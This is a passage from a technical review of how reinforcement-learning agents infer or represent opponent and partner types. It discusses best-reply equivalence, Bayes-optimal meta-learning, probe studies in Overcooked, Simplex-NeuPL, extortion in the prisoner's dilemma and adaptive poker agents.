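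An agent that considers only the most likely opponent type can choose a worse reply. Suppose types A and B each have a probability of 0.3 and C has 0.4. The best reply to the opponent's type earns 1, any other reply earns 0, and x is the best reply to both A and B. C is the most likely type, but the best reply to C earns only 0.4 on average, while x earns 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to longer games. Let Q(H, a, θ) be what the agent earns on average against type θ if it takes action a after history H and then continues with its usual policy. The value of the action is

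Σ P(θ | H) Q(H, a, θ).

If A and B have the same Q for every action at every history the agent can reach, their two terms combine into [P(A | H) + P(B | H)] Q(H, a, A), so only the sum of their probabilities matters. Q must match for the actions the agent rejects as well as the one it takes. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat don't meet this condition, because they give the agent the same reward only until it defects.

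Sharing a best reply is a weaker condition than sharing action values, and it isn't enough to let an agent treat two opponents as the same while it is still unsure which opponent it faces. In a modified example, x earns 1 against A and 10 against B, y earns 3 against C, and every other combination earns 0, so x is the best reply to both A and B. But if C has a probability of one half, the agent should play y when the other half lies on A (expecting 1.5 rather than 0.5) and x when it lies on B (expecting 5 rather than 1.5).

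An agent may also need to separate A from B to keep its estimate of C up to date. With the original payoffs, suppose that A always moves left, B always moves right, C moves either way with equal chance, and all three are equally likely at first. After one move to the left, P(C) is 1/3 and the agent plays x. If the opponent then moves right, it must be C, because the first move ruled out B and the second ruled out A. An agent that had stored only P(C) = 1/3 could not conclude this, because if the remaining 2/3 were on B, the same move to the right would lower P(C) to 1/5. The agent therefore has to remember that the first move ruled out B, even though this did not affect its reply at the time.

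The argument shows which information is worth having, but it doesn't imply that an agent will discard the rest. An ordinary reward does not penalise a network for storing useless facts, and a memory that tracks an opponent's moves closely enough to detect C will often separate A from B by accident. *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) considers agents that must weigh the usefulness of information about others against the burden of storing it. Such agents would have a reason to forget the difference between A and B, but for most trained agents in this field, the only such burden is a limited memory.

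### How few types an agent may need

The idea also exists for agents that act alone. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, McCallum describes a learner that builds up a memory because it cannot see everything relevant about its surroundings. The memory is a set of internal states, and the learner splits a state in two only when the split helps it predict its reward. It therefore creates only as much memory as the task needs, which may be far less than a full model of its world would take.

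Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, applied similar reasoning to models of other agents. In their simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on and a teacher may punish any of them. The bully does not know how much the teacher cares about each of the three students. Dividing her concern among them in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers, and she has 2,401 possible punishment policies. Pynadath and Marsella reduced the list of teachers in three ways:

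- Behaviour equivalence merges two models of the teacher if they lead to the same policy.
- Utility equivalence merges them if the bully loses nothing by mistaking one for the other, even though the two teachers may act differently.
- Approximate utility equivalence merges them if the loss stays below a chosen threshold.

They repeated the exercise for 66 kinds of bully, who differed in how much they wanted power, approval from the onlooker and harm to the victim. Merging by behaviour left each bully with four or five teachers to consider, and merging by utility left between two and four. For example, if the onlooker will laugh at the victim whatever the teacher does, the bully can ignore whether she punishes the onlooker. Seven kinds of bully could treat all teachers as one and lose no more than 10% of their expected utility. Another kind still needed four models of the teacher even if it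 accepted a loss of 25%.

Most of the reduction, from 66 models to four or five, came from merging teachers who behave identically, a step that also follows from the behavioural view. The best-reply view accounts only for the smaller second step. Pynadath and Marsella also compare models two at a time, which does not cover a bully who is undecided between several teachers with unequal stakes. Their algorithm starts from the complete list of models and works out the consequences of each mistake, so it shows what an agent could safely ignore. A network trained for reward may not ignore the same things.

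Developers can use the same principle when they choose training partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best reply to every possible partner. The set is minimal if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best reply. A training population then needs only one partner from each group of partners that share a best reply.

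Nobody can list every possible partner, so their algorithm, L-BRDiv, approximates the set by training K policies for the agent together with K partners. Let J(i, j) be the score of agent policy i with partner j. The algorithm maximises the sum of the matched scores J(i, i) on the condition that, for every other pair j,

J(j, i) + τ ≤ J(i, i) and J(i, j) + τ ≤ J(i, i),

where τ is a small positive number. The conditions make each policy the best of the K replies to its own partner, and prevent the algorithm from finding the same pair twice. Earlier methods pushed the mismatched scores as low as possible, which can produce partners who sabotage the game whenever the agent departs from the expected script. L-BRDiv only requires a small gap. Rahman and colleagues found that it produced more robust agents than those methods across a broader range of two-player games, because it kept finding partners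 that called for new replies while the other methods found redundant ones.

In a population built this way, every difference between groups matters to the agent's choice of policy. That is good for training, but researchers cannot use such a population to decide between the behavioural view and the best-reply view, because an agent that identified its partner's policy would sort partners the same way as one that identified only the right reply. To separate the two views, researchers need a population in which some members behave differently but have the same best reply.

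### When reward fails to teach a useful distinction

Training may never lead an agent to learn a fact, even one that would help it a great deal. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with small artificial machines whose hidden state an agent has to track. In one task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears, and the agent earns 1 at the end if the number of 1s is even. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. An agent that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even can win three quarters of the time, while random play wins half.

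Agents trained with A2C, a simple reinforcement learning method, did no better than random play, and a probe could not read the hidden state from their memory. Five times as much training did not help on this task. A stronger method, PPO, reached about 80% of the best possible score. The probe then beat the strategy of always guessing the most common state by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with about 46 points when Allchin trained the same kind of network directly to report the state. The network could therefore hold the information, but training on reward alone was a poor way to get it to do so. The hardest machines were those in which no symbol ever brings two different states together, so an agent that loses track of the state never gets a chance to start afresh. The trained agents failed the probe test on 86 of 103 such machines.

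An opponent's type should usually be easier to learn than the state of these machines, because it stays fixed for the whole match and many of the opponent's moves give evidence of it. Another of Allchin's experiments supports this. In a task that requires counting in fives, the probe's margin over guessing rose from 14 points to 38 when an extra signal revealed the state on one step in ten. But if an opponent reveals its type in a single early move, the agent must learn to remember that move even though the reward comes much later, and training may fail to teach it this. The absence of a type estimate is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no use for one.

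### Partners who work at different speeds

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested whether agents come to represent their partners when doing so affects their choices. The agents played Overcooked, with the work divided into two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Partners differed in how many time steps they had to wait between actions in each subtask, so a partner might prepare ingredients quickly and serve slowly, or the other way round. The agent had an extra action that set its partner's subtask.

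The agent was an ordinary recurrent network with 128 numbers in its hidden state. It had no module for modelling partners and no training signal about them. Its reward came from delivered soups, with additional rewards for useful kitchen work during the first third of training. The partners' waiting times in training came from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9}, and those in testing came from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}. For comparison, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained three other agents:

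- an agent without memory;
- a recurrent agent that trained with only one partner;
- a recurrent agent that met the full range of partners but could not tell them what to do. Its partner changed subtask halfway through, so that the agent could observe both speeds.

In tests across five kitchens, the main agent earned more than both the agent without memory and the agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving its partners the subtask they were faster at.

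Mon-Williams and colleagues then recorded the agents' hidden states during 20 games with each of 46 partners in each kitchen (an appendix gives the number of test partners as 24). They trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each subtask from the average hidden state up to a given moment. At the start of a game, the probes were no more accurate than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner. Accuracy was highest for the main agent, lower for the agent trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent that could not allocate tasks.

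The best-reply view predicts the difference between the first and last of these. Both agents trained with many partners, but only the main agent could use knowledge of a partner's speeds to decide who should do what. The other agent could still use that knowledge to take over work its partner did slowly, so the view predicts a weaker estimate rather than none. The two agents also had different experiences, because an agent that gives orders influences what its partner does and therefore what there is to remember. This may explain some of the difference in probe accuracy.

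The agent trained with one partner is evidence that agents can store information about partners by accident. Its partner's speeds never varied, so training could not reward it for recording them. Yet its memory carried some information about the speeds of new partners, presumably because the agent tracks the state of the kitchen, which depends on how fast its partner works.

Mon-Williams and colleagues report a result in their appendix that fits the best-reply view well. Their agent normally had to wait two steps between actions. When they made it faster, it was under less pressure to model its partner and settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties. This fits the view because an agent that can do nearly everything itself has the same best reply to every partner.

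In a second experiment, the partner changed during half of the training games, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In test games in three kitchens, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving after 300 of the 600 steps. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving, and soup production rose again after the change. In a two-dimensional map of the agent's hidden states, the states moved from the region typical of games with the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second. The agent could therefore revise the estimate of its partner that it held in memory.

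The third experiment removed nearly all direct evidence about the partner by giving "blind" agents only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The partners prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The blind recurrent agent trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

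Mon-Williams and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the blind agents also model their partners. This is plausible, since an agent can notice that a pot that should be full is still empty. But the scores also fit the view that agents can win without identifying anyone. Three of the six test partners acted at random at least 90% of the time, and an agent that had trained with unreliable partners might have learned to do more of the work itself with everyone. A probe, or a comparison of how the agent behaved with good and bad partners, would be better evidence than the average score.

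The experiments with sighted agents also have limits. Partners varied in speed, which is an ability rather than a goal, and they had few goals of their own to infer because they did whatever subtask they were told to do. The probes also trained and tested on the same partners, using 16 of the 20 games for each combination of speeds for training and the other 4 for testing. A probe could therefore learn to recognise each combination separately, so its accuracy does not show that the hidden state would correctly represent a partner with an unfamiliar combination. Mon-Williams and colleagues also kept only the best of five training runs in each kitchen, so the results do not show how reliably training produces such estimates.

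The probes also do not show whether the agent kept *only* what changed its best reply, because they measured each speed separately. To allocate the work, the agent may only need to know which subtask its partner does faster. It would then give the same orders to a partner with waiting times of 2 and 8 as to one with 3 and 10. If its memory separated those two partners as clearly as it separated partners who needed opposite orders, it would be tracking more than the best reply requires.

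### Predicting the agent's own reward

Developers who add an opponent model to an agent usually decide in advance what it should predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right choice depends on the game. Their system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders, all of which receive the agent's observations and previous actions. Each learns to produce a vector from which a decoder can predict one thing:

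- the opponents' next actions;
- what the opponents currently observe;
- the state of the game a step or two later;
- the agent's own reward over the next few steps.

A further layer gives each encoder a weight for every component of the combined vector, which the agent's policy takes as input. Each encoder is trained only on its own prediction task, but the weights are trained on the agent's reward, so they can rise for information that helps the agent play and fall for information that does not.

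The reward encoder is the closest of the four to the best-reply view. It learns by a matching task, in which it has to pick out the reward total that actually followed from a batch of totals taken from other moments. This pushes up the mutual information between its vector z and future rewards. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify it with a bound on how uncertain the agent remains about its total future reward G. With U for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, o for the current observation, r for the rewards up to a fixed horizon and I for mutual information, the bound is

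U(G | o, z) ≤ U(r) − I(z; r) + C.

The derivation splits G into the reward before the horizon and the reward after it. The uncertainty about a sum cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. C covers the part after the horizon and does not depend on z. The part before the horizon is no more uncertain than the individual rewards that make it up, and knowing z reduces the uncertainty about those rewards from U(r) to U(r) − I(z; r). The upper limit on the agent's uncertainty about G therefore falls as z reveals more about the coming rewards.

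Predicting rewards and choosing the best reply can require different distinctions between opponents. Suppose action x earns 1 and action y earns 0 against one opponent, while x earns 5 and y earns 4 against another. The reward encoder has to separate these opponents to predict rewards, but x is better by the same margin against both, so the agent gains nothing from the distinction. The reverse can also happen. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses each move with equal probability wins, draws and loses equally often against a player who always chooses rock and against one who always chooses scissors. Its future rewards therefore contain no information about which player it faces, even though the best replies differ. The encoder can learn to separate the two players only after the agent stops choosing its moves with equal probability.

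Future rewards also depend on much besides the opponent, such as how close the agent is to food, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues checked whether the vectors carry information about the opponent. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 games to identify the opponent from the reward encoder's vector or from the combined vector, and tested it on 400 more. As a control, they applied the same classifier to an encoder of the same design with random weights. This control is stricter than the random numbers that Mon-Williams and colleagues used, because even an untrained recurrent network summarises the game so far, and a classifier may be able to recognise an opponent from that summary.

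Both trained vectors identified opponents well above chance and better than the untrained encoder in all three games tested: Kuhn poker (a three-card game), a chase in which the agent is the prey, and a foraging game. In Kuhn poker, the untrained encoder stayed near chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training.

The test shows that a vector trained to predict rewards can reveal who the opponent is, but not whether the vector ignores differences that don't affect the reply. Kuhn poker would be a good game for testing this. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues describe each opponent by two probabilities, one of betting with the lowest card after the agent passes and the other of calling a bet with the middle card. They divide the possible opponents into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy, and draw one of their unseen opponents from each region.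 Each of these opponents therefore needs a different reply, so a vector that distinguishes the replies also distinguishes the opponents. An experiment with several opponents from one region could show whether the vectors still distinguish opponents that share a winning counter-strategy.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues estimated each encoder's importance from how strongly small changes in its output would affect the result, and found that it varied from game to game. Each encoder generally contributed between 10% and 45%, and the reward encoder contributed the most in two of the four games. In Kuhn poker, the encoders for the opponent's observations and for future states mattered more, which makes sense because the agent needs to estimate a hidden card.

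Policies that used a single encoder showed a similar pattern. The reward encoder was the best of the four in the chase and the foraging game, but it did poorly in Kuhn poker. The action encoder was generally weak, although it was highly competitive in a football game. The reward encoder probably struggled in poker because the result of a single hand depends heavily on the cards, which makes it a noisy signal of how the opponent plays. The opponent's observations include its card, and an agent that can estimate the card can work out the reward for itself. The best-reply view describes what an agent should ultimately keep, but the agent may learn it most directly by predicting something other than reward.

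MIX generally matched or beat an agent with no opponent model, a method that predicts future states, LIAM and MeLIBA. Its lead was greatest against the most varied opponents, as one would expect if MIX helps the agent adapt to different types. But it also had a clear lead in the football game, where all six opponents followed the same built-in program and there was no type to infer. Some of its benefit must therefore come from better predictions of how a match will develop, whoever the opponent is.

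### Recognising an opponent and knowing how to beat it

If agents need only what affects their payoffs, researchers can judge a representation of a policy by how well it predicts payoffs. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several representations in this way. Two of them come from encoders trained on recordings of play. The first encoder learns only to tell policies apart, by giving similar vectors to two games by the same policy and different vectors to games by different policies. The second also learns to imitate policies by predicting their actions.

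The table shows how well each encoder did with 500 policies it had not seen in training. For identification, a classifier had to name the policy behind a new recording, and guessing would have been right 0.2% of the time. For payoffs, a linear predictor had to predict the result of a match between two policies from their vectors. The payoff figures show how much it reduced the squared error compared with always predicting the average result.

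| Test | Encoder trained on identity | Encoder trained on imitation and identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, Leduc poker | 57.8% | 38.9% |
| Identification, Liar's Dice | 89.5% | 76.6% |
| Payoff prediction, Leduc poker | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Payoff prediction, Liar's Dice | 41.9% | 49.6% |

The encoder that was better at recognising policies was worse at predicting how they would fare against one another. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because imitation requires the vector to record how often a policy takes each action, and those frequencies determine the payoffs. Training an encoder to tell policies apart rewards it for recording any difference between them, however little it affects the result.

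They then tested whether the vectors could help a player choose a reply. The player had a library of 450 policies and knew how each did against all the others. On meeting one of 50 new opponents, it predicted each library policy's payoff from that policy's results against the library members most similar to the opponent, then played the policy with the highest prediction. In Liar's Dice, the player averaged 0.351 with the vectors trained on identity. Always playing the library policy with the best average record gave 0.343, and a perfect choice for each opponent would have given 0.538, so the vectors achieved about 4% of the possible gain. In Leduc poker, they achieved about 1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The second encoder's vectors were so similar to one another that using them amounted to playing the policy with the best average record.

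Wang and colleagues also trained a new measure of similarity to match the payoffs as closely as possible, but it did no better. They conclude that the vectors contain enough information to recognise an opponent but not enough to exploit it. This applies only to opponents outside the library, because the player could have looked up the best reply to any opponent in it. The policies were also untrained networks with random weights, so an opponent's nearest neighbours in the library may have had little in common with it strategically. Trained players might be easier to generalise between, because they share strategies that work.

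The result means researchers cannot infer from a successful identity probe that an agent has the information it needs to choose a reply. The result does not show what information agents trained for reward keep, because neither encoder was trained on reward.

The same work comes closer to testing that with vectors from neural population learning, or NeuPL, in which a single network plays all the policies in a population and a vector sets which one it plays. Each policy learns to be a best reply to a mixture of the others, so training for reward shapes the vectors. In Leduc poker, a linear predictor used these vectors to estimate how much a perfect opponent would win against each policy, and its error was 79.5% lower than that of always predicting the average. Wang and colleagues also trained a player to reply to any policy given its vector. It earned 0.260 per game, compared with 0.080 for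 a player given random vectors and 0.924 for perfect replies. The vectors therefore carried useful information about payoffs, although the player was far from making full use of it. The other tests used different policies, so these figures do not show that NeuPL's vectors are better than those learned from recordings. The player also received each opponent's vector directly, whereas an agent in a real match would first have to infer it from the opponent's moves.

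## Whether agents trained only for reward infer who they face

The reply player in the NeuPL tests received its opponent's vector directly, but most agents have to infer their opponent's type from its moves. Developers can train an agent to do this by adding a network that predicts what the opponent will do, as in LIAM, or what it has built, as in ROA-Star. It is less clear whether an agent trained only for reward, without such a network, learns to infer its opponent's type.

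### Why reward alone could be enough

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that agents trained only for reward can infer who they face. Their argument applies to any agent with a memory that trains on many tasks without knowing which one it currently has, and playing against an opponent drawn from a population is such a task.

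As an example of the argument, take the noisy prisoner's dilemma with three types of opponent. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 training games each against always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, and always opens by cooperating and then defecting. The opponent will answer with cooperation and then defection in about 90 games against always-cooperate, 90 against always-defect and 810 against tit-for-tat. The agent cannot tell these 990 games apart, so training can only teach it one way to continue in all of them. Tit-for-tat is the opponent in 810 of the 990, or 9/11, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. The agent does not have to calculate this posterior, because the games that share a history contain the types in the right proportions.

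An action's average reward over those games is therefore the posterior-weighted sum Σ P(θ | H) Q(H, a, θ). An agent that learns to take the action with the highest average acts as if it had applied Bayes' rule. A policy that does this after every history is called Bayes-optimal. Like the HBA planner, it tests its opponent exactly as much as is worthwhile.

To play this way, the agent's memory must separate histories that require different actions. Ortega and colleagues describe such a memory as a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that is as useful for the task as the whole history. For example, suppose an agent has to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at first. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the agent only needs to remember the number of heads, h, and tails, t, and should predict heads on the next toss with probability (h + 1)/(h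 + t + 2).

The argument applies only to a policy that reaches the maximum of the training objective, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It also requires a network that can represent this policy and an opponent that comes from the training population. The objective, like any ordinary reward, does nothing to keep the memory small. And if one way of playing is best against every opponent, the Bayes-optimal policy is to play that way and ignore the evidence about the opponent. The argument therefore predicts inference only where it increases reward, and is compatible with the view that league-trained agents win without identifying anyone.

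A league also departs from the theory because its members and their frequencies keep changing. Ortega and colleagues suggest that developers could change the frequencies according to the agent's performance, to make the agent more sensitive to risk. AlphaStar's matchmaker did something similar by favouring opponents that the agent was losing to. An agent trained this way would presumably act on a prior that exaggerates how common dangerous opponents are, and would need more evidence before it stopped guarding against them.

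### Tests against exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 small tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. In the other four, an agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each 20-step game had new average payouts, hidden from the agent as an opponent's type would be. After training, the recurrent agents behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal solution, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

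Mikulik and colleagues also checked whether the trained agents worked the same way internally as the Bayes-optimal ones. One system *simulates* another if a mapping between their internal states preserves both the outputs and the transitions between states. The Bayes-optimal agents could simulate the trained ones well, but the reverse was not always true, probably because the trained networks kept unnecessary distinctions. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states.

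Mikulik and colleagues could also map the memory of an untrained network closely onto the exact solution's states in the slot machine tasks. They suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights ends up in a different state after each history. Its memory would then contain the game's history in scrambled form, and a flexible enough mapping could compute the posterior from it. A researcher who trains a probe on an agent's memory therefore has to consider whether the agent or the probe made the inference.

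Training on reward alone is less dependable in harder tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary recurrent agent with a similar one whose memory was trained to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the best possible return in most tasks, but the predictive agent's memory matched the exact posterior more closely.

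One of the harder tasks had eleven slot machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout showed which machine paid 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 meant it was the third. The ordinary agent learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use this information. Only the predictive agent learned the best policy. An agent that remembers an opponent's revealing early move may therefore still fail to act on it.

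### Simplex-NeuPL

Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, looked for this kind of inference in an agent that plays against a population. Their method, Simplex-NeuPL, extends NeuPL. It trains up to eight policies, and each one after the first learns a best reply to a Nash equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. The network that the policies share also learns to reply to any other mixture of them.

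The network receives the mixture as an input σ, which lists the probability of meeting each policy. Before each training game, the procedure picks a σ, either from the mixtures used to build the population or at random from all possible mixtures. It then draws an opponent according to σ and tells the agent σ, but not which opponent was drawn. This is Harsanyi's lottery, with σ as the agent's prior. At test time, an *informed* agent receives the true σ, while an *uninformed* agent receives a σ that makes all the policies equally likely.

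The first test game was a small version of goofspiel. Two players each hold cards numbered 1 to 5 and bid one of them for each of five point cards, which appear in descending order. The higher bid wins the points. Players find out who won but never see the other's bid. The first policy in the population bids at random. The second bids 5 for the 5, 4 for the 4 and so on, which is the best reply to random bidding. The third beats the second by giving up the 5 and winning the other four cards.

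A player can learn a lot from one result, even without seeing any bids. Suppose these three policies are equally likely and the agent bids 3 for the first card. The second policy bids 5 and wins, the third bids 1 and loses, and the random bidder wins two times in five. If the agent loses the card, the posterior is 5/7 for the second policy, 2/7 for the random bidder and 0 for the third. Later in the game, the calculation must sum over every order in which the opponent could have played its cards. There are only 120 orders, so Liu and colleagues could compute the posterior exactly.

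They then trained a readout, a small network that takes σ and the agent's internal summary of the game and estimates which policy the opponent uses. They blocked the readout's training signal from reaching the rest of the agent, so the readout could not affect how the agent played or what it stored. Before the first bid, the readout reproduced the prior. As the game went on, it gave more probability to the true opponent and closely followed the exact posterior. With the uninformed agent, the readout started from even odds and soon caught up.

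The goofspiel result is weaker evidence than it seems for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that population training alone made the agent's summary of the game predictive of the opponent. The agent did not need a memory, because its input at every turn included its full history of observations and actions. The readout was trained on the correct answers, so it could have learned to compute the posterior from any summary that preserved this history, perhaps even one produced by an untrained network. Liu and colleagues report no test with an untrained network to rule this out. Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point, because their probes did better on agents that could use knowledge of a partner than on agents of the same design that had less use for it.

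The rewards in goofspiel do not settle the matter either. The informed agent earned nearly as much as an exact best reply to the mixture, so it must have made most of the inferences worth making. But the comparison included no agent that knew σ and ignored the history, so it is unclear how much those inferences added to its reward. The uninformed agent earned markedly less than the informed one, and about as much as a Nash mixture that picks one of the population's policies before the game. But a goofspiel player has already played some of its cards by the time it recognises its opponent.

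### A game that allows time to look

The second game, running-with-scissors, gives players time to observe each other before they commit. Two players walk around a map collecting rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only a 4-by-4 patch in front of it. The game ends when one player tags the other or after 500 steps. The players then compare what they have collected under the usual rules of rock-paper-scissors. The agent in this game had a recurrent memory, which it needed because a single view reveals little about the opponent.

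Liu and colleagues tested several ways of playing against random mixtures of the eight policies. One was to draw a policy from the Nash mixture before the game and keep to it, and another was to draw one with equal probabilities. The uninformed agent earned much more reward than either. Drawing from the Nash mixture gave a positive average return, but a player doing so couldn't switch policies after seeing what the opponent was collecting.

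The agent probably had to adapt to earn as much as it did, because the population included policies that collected mainly rock, mainly paper or mainly scissors, and no fixed choice beats all three. The uninformed agent also beat the Nash mixture in the game where players can look before committing, but not in goofspiel, where every bid counts immediately, which fits the theory. Part of its lead over the Nash mixture may still have nothing to do with recognising opponents. Nash play is cautious, and a fixed policy trained against the whole population might also have earned more than the Nash mixture against random mixtures.

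### Opponents from another population

To see how the uninformed agent would represent strangers, Liu and colleagues trained a second population separately, starting from the same first policy. The readout could describe these new opponents only in terms of the agent's own population, so the researchers checked whether it chose similar policies. They measured the divergence D(i, j) between each familiar policy i and each new policy j, which is 0 if the two act identically. With p(i) as the probability that the readout gives to policy i, the score for opponent j is

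Σ p(i) D(i, j).

Suppose a new opponent has a divergence of 0.1 from one familiar policy and 0.5 from another. The score is 0.30 if the readout assigns each policy a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0.22 if it assigns 0.7 to the closer policy and 0.3 to the other.

The scores fell early in the games, so the agent's memory of a new opponent came to resemble its memory of familiar opponents that behaved similarly. The readout did worse in long games, but few games lasted that long. The new opponents were also not very different from the familiar ones. Both populations had developed policies that specialised in rock, paper and scissors, so several new opponents had a close counterpart in the agent's own population, though the later policies had less in common.

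The mix of training games affected how well the agent played against new opponents. When Liu and colleagues left out the random mixtures, the uninformed agent earned less against the second population. It also did worse when they trained it only on random mixtures, perhaps because too little training went into building strong opponents.

Like any posterior, the readout only ranks the types on its list, so it cannot represent an opponent as unlike any in the population. A Bayes-optimal agent has the same limitation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the odds. It also modifies the training procedure so that agents act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge.

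### Prisoners who do not know whom they face

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied inference in games where players can also gain by cooperating. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scored 1 if both cooperated, 0 if both defected, 2 if only that player defected and −1 if only that player cooperated.

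In training, an agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a scripted opponent. Each scripted opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues used two kinds of learning agent, both with recurrent networks. A2C agents learned from reward alone. PPI agents also learned to predict their own actions, observations and rewards, and chose moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. Their networks had already trained on 200,000 games between scripted opponents. Since an observation in this game includes the opponent's last move, PPI agents trained directly on predicting their opponents, so only the A2C results show what agents can learn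 from reward alone.

Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. They learned to defect instead when Weis and colleagues trained them without scripted opponents. They also learned to defect when they received, at the start of each game, either a scripted opponent's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner.

Knowing the opponent led to a worse result, probably because it split the task in two. An agent could learn to exploit scripted opponents and, separately, to play against other learners, and independent learners that train only with one another tend to end up defecting. Without that information, an agent had to find out how each opponent responded to its moves, including opponents that were trying to find out the same about it.

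### Why adaptation invites extortion

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability x after the agent cooperates and with probability y after the agent defects. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(x − y). Except in the last round, the agent should therefore cooperate if x − y is above one half and defect if it is below.

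An opponent can exploit an agent that adapts, because the agent looks for the best reply to whatever treatment it receives. If the opponent sets x to 0.6 and y to 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points per round, while one that always defects soon earns nothing. The agent's best reply is to cooperate, which gives the opponent 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points per round. Game theorists call this extortion, and it would not work on an agent that always defected.

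To trace the effect in separate experiments, Weis and colleagues first trained agents only against scripted opponents, and these agents learned to find the best reply within a game. They then froze one of the agents and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unequal terms. In the A2C version, the new agent earned about 1.25, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The irregular course of play suggested a more complicated strategy than ordinary extortion. In the PPI version, the new agent earned about 0.9 and extorted its opponent in a more regular way.

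When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Cooperation increased during individual games, and training then reinforced it. With A2C, however, some runs later returned to mutual defection.

In the mixed training, a single network had to play both scripted opponents and learners. Partway through training, both kinds of agent began games against fellow learners by attempting extortion, then cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against scripted opponents that did not reciprocate. Since the A2C agents had no label and were trained only on reward, this is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to adapt to its opponent.

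The agents are unlikely to have learned to cooperate out of habit from playing generous scripted opponents. If x and y are drawn at random between 0 and 1, x − y exceeds one half only one time in eight. This is a rough guide, since the scripted opponents' moves also depended on their own last move, but it suggests that defection was usually the better reply.

### A poker agent without its history

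The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* has an extra network that processes the opponent's past play. This network learns only from the agent's results, with no separate training signal for identifying opponents. The agent trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of older versions, and several hand-written weak players. The weak players included a "maniac" that nearly always raises, a "folder" that nearly always folds, and a "calling station" that never folds.

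The developers tested the trained agent twice, once normally and once with the earlier hands hidden. In the second test, it could still see its cards and the betting in the current hand. The table compares the agent's average winnings, in big blinds per hand, with those of a computed equilibrium policy and the average that a perfect reply to each opponent would earn.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium policy | Agent, history hidden | Agent, history visible | Perfect replies |
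|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, held out | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, held out | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Hiding the history cut the agent's winnings by half or more in every case. The missing input does not seem to have hurt the agent by confusing it, because in Leduc the agent without its history still earned about as much as another agent that had trained only in a league and had no history network. The agent therefore used earlier hands to choose its actions. It probably also chose different actions for different opponents, because they call for opposite adjustments, with bluffing working well against a folder but never against a calling station.

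The agent generalised less well than its raw winnings suggest. In Leduc, it won slightly more from held-out opponents than from familiar ones, but the held-out opponents were easier to exploit. It won about 72% of what perfect replies would have won against familiar opponents and 60% against held-out ones. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 94% and 49%. Many held-out opponents were also variations on familiar styles, such as a milder maniac.

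### What successful adaptation leaves open

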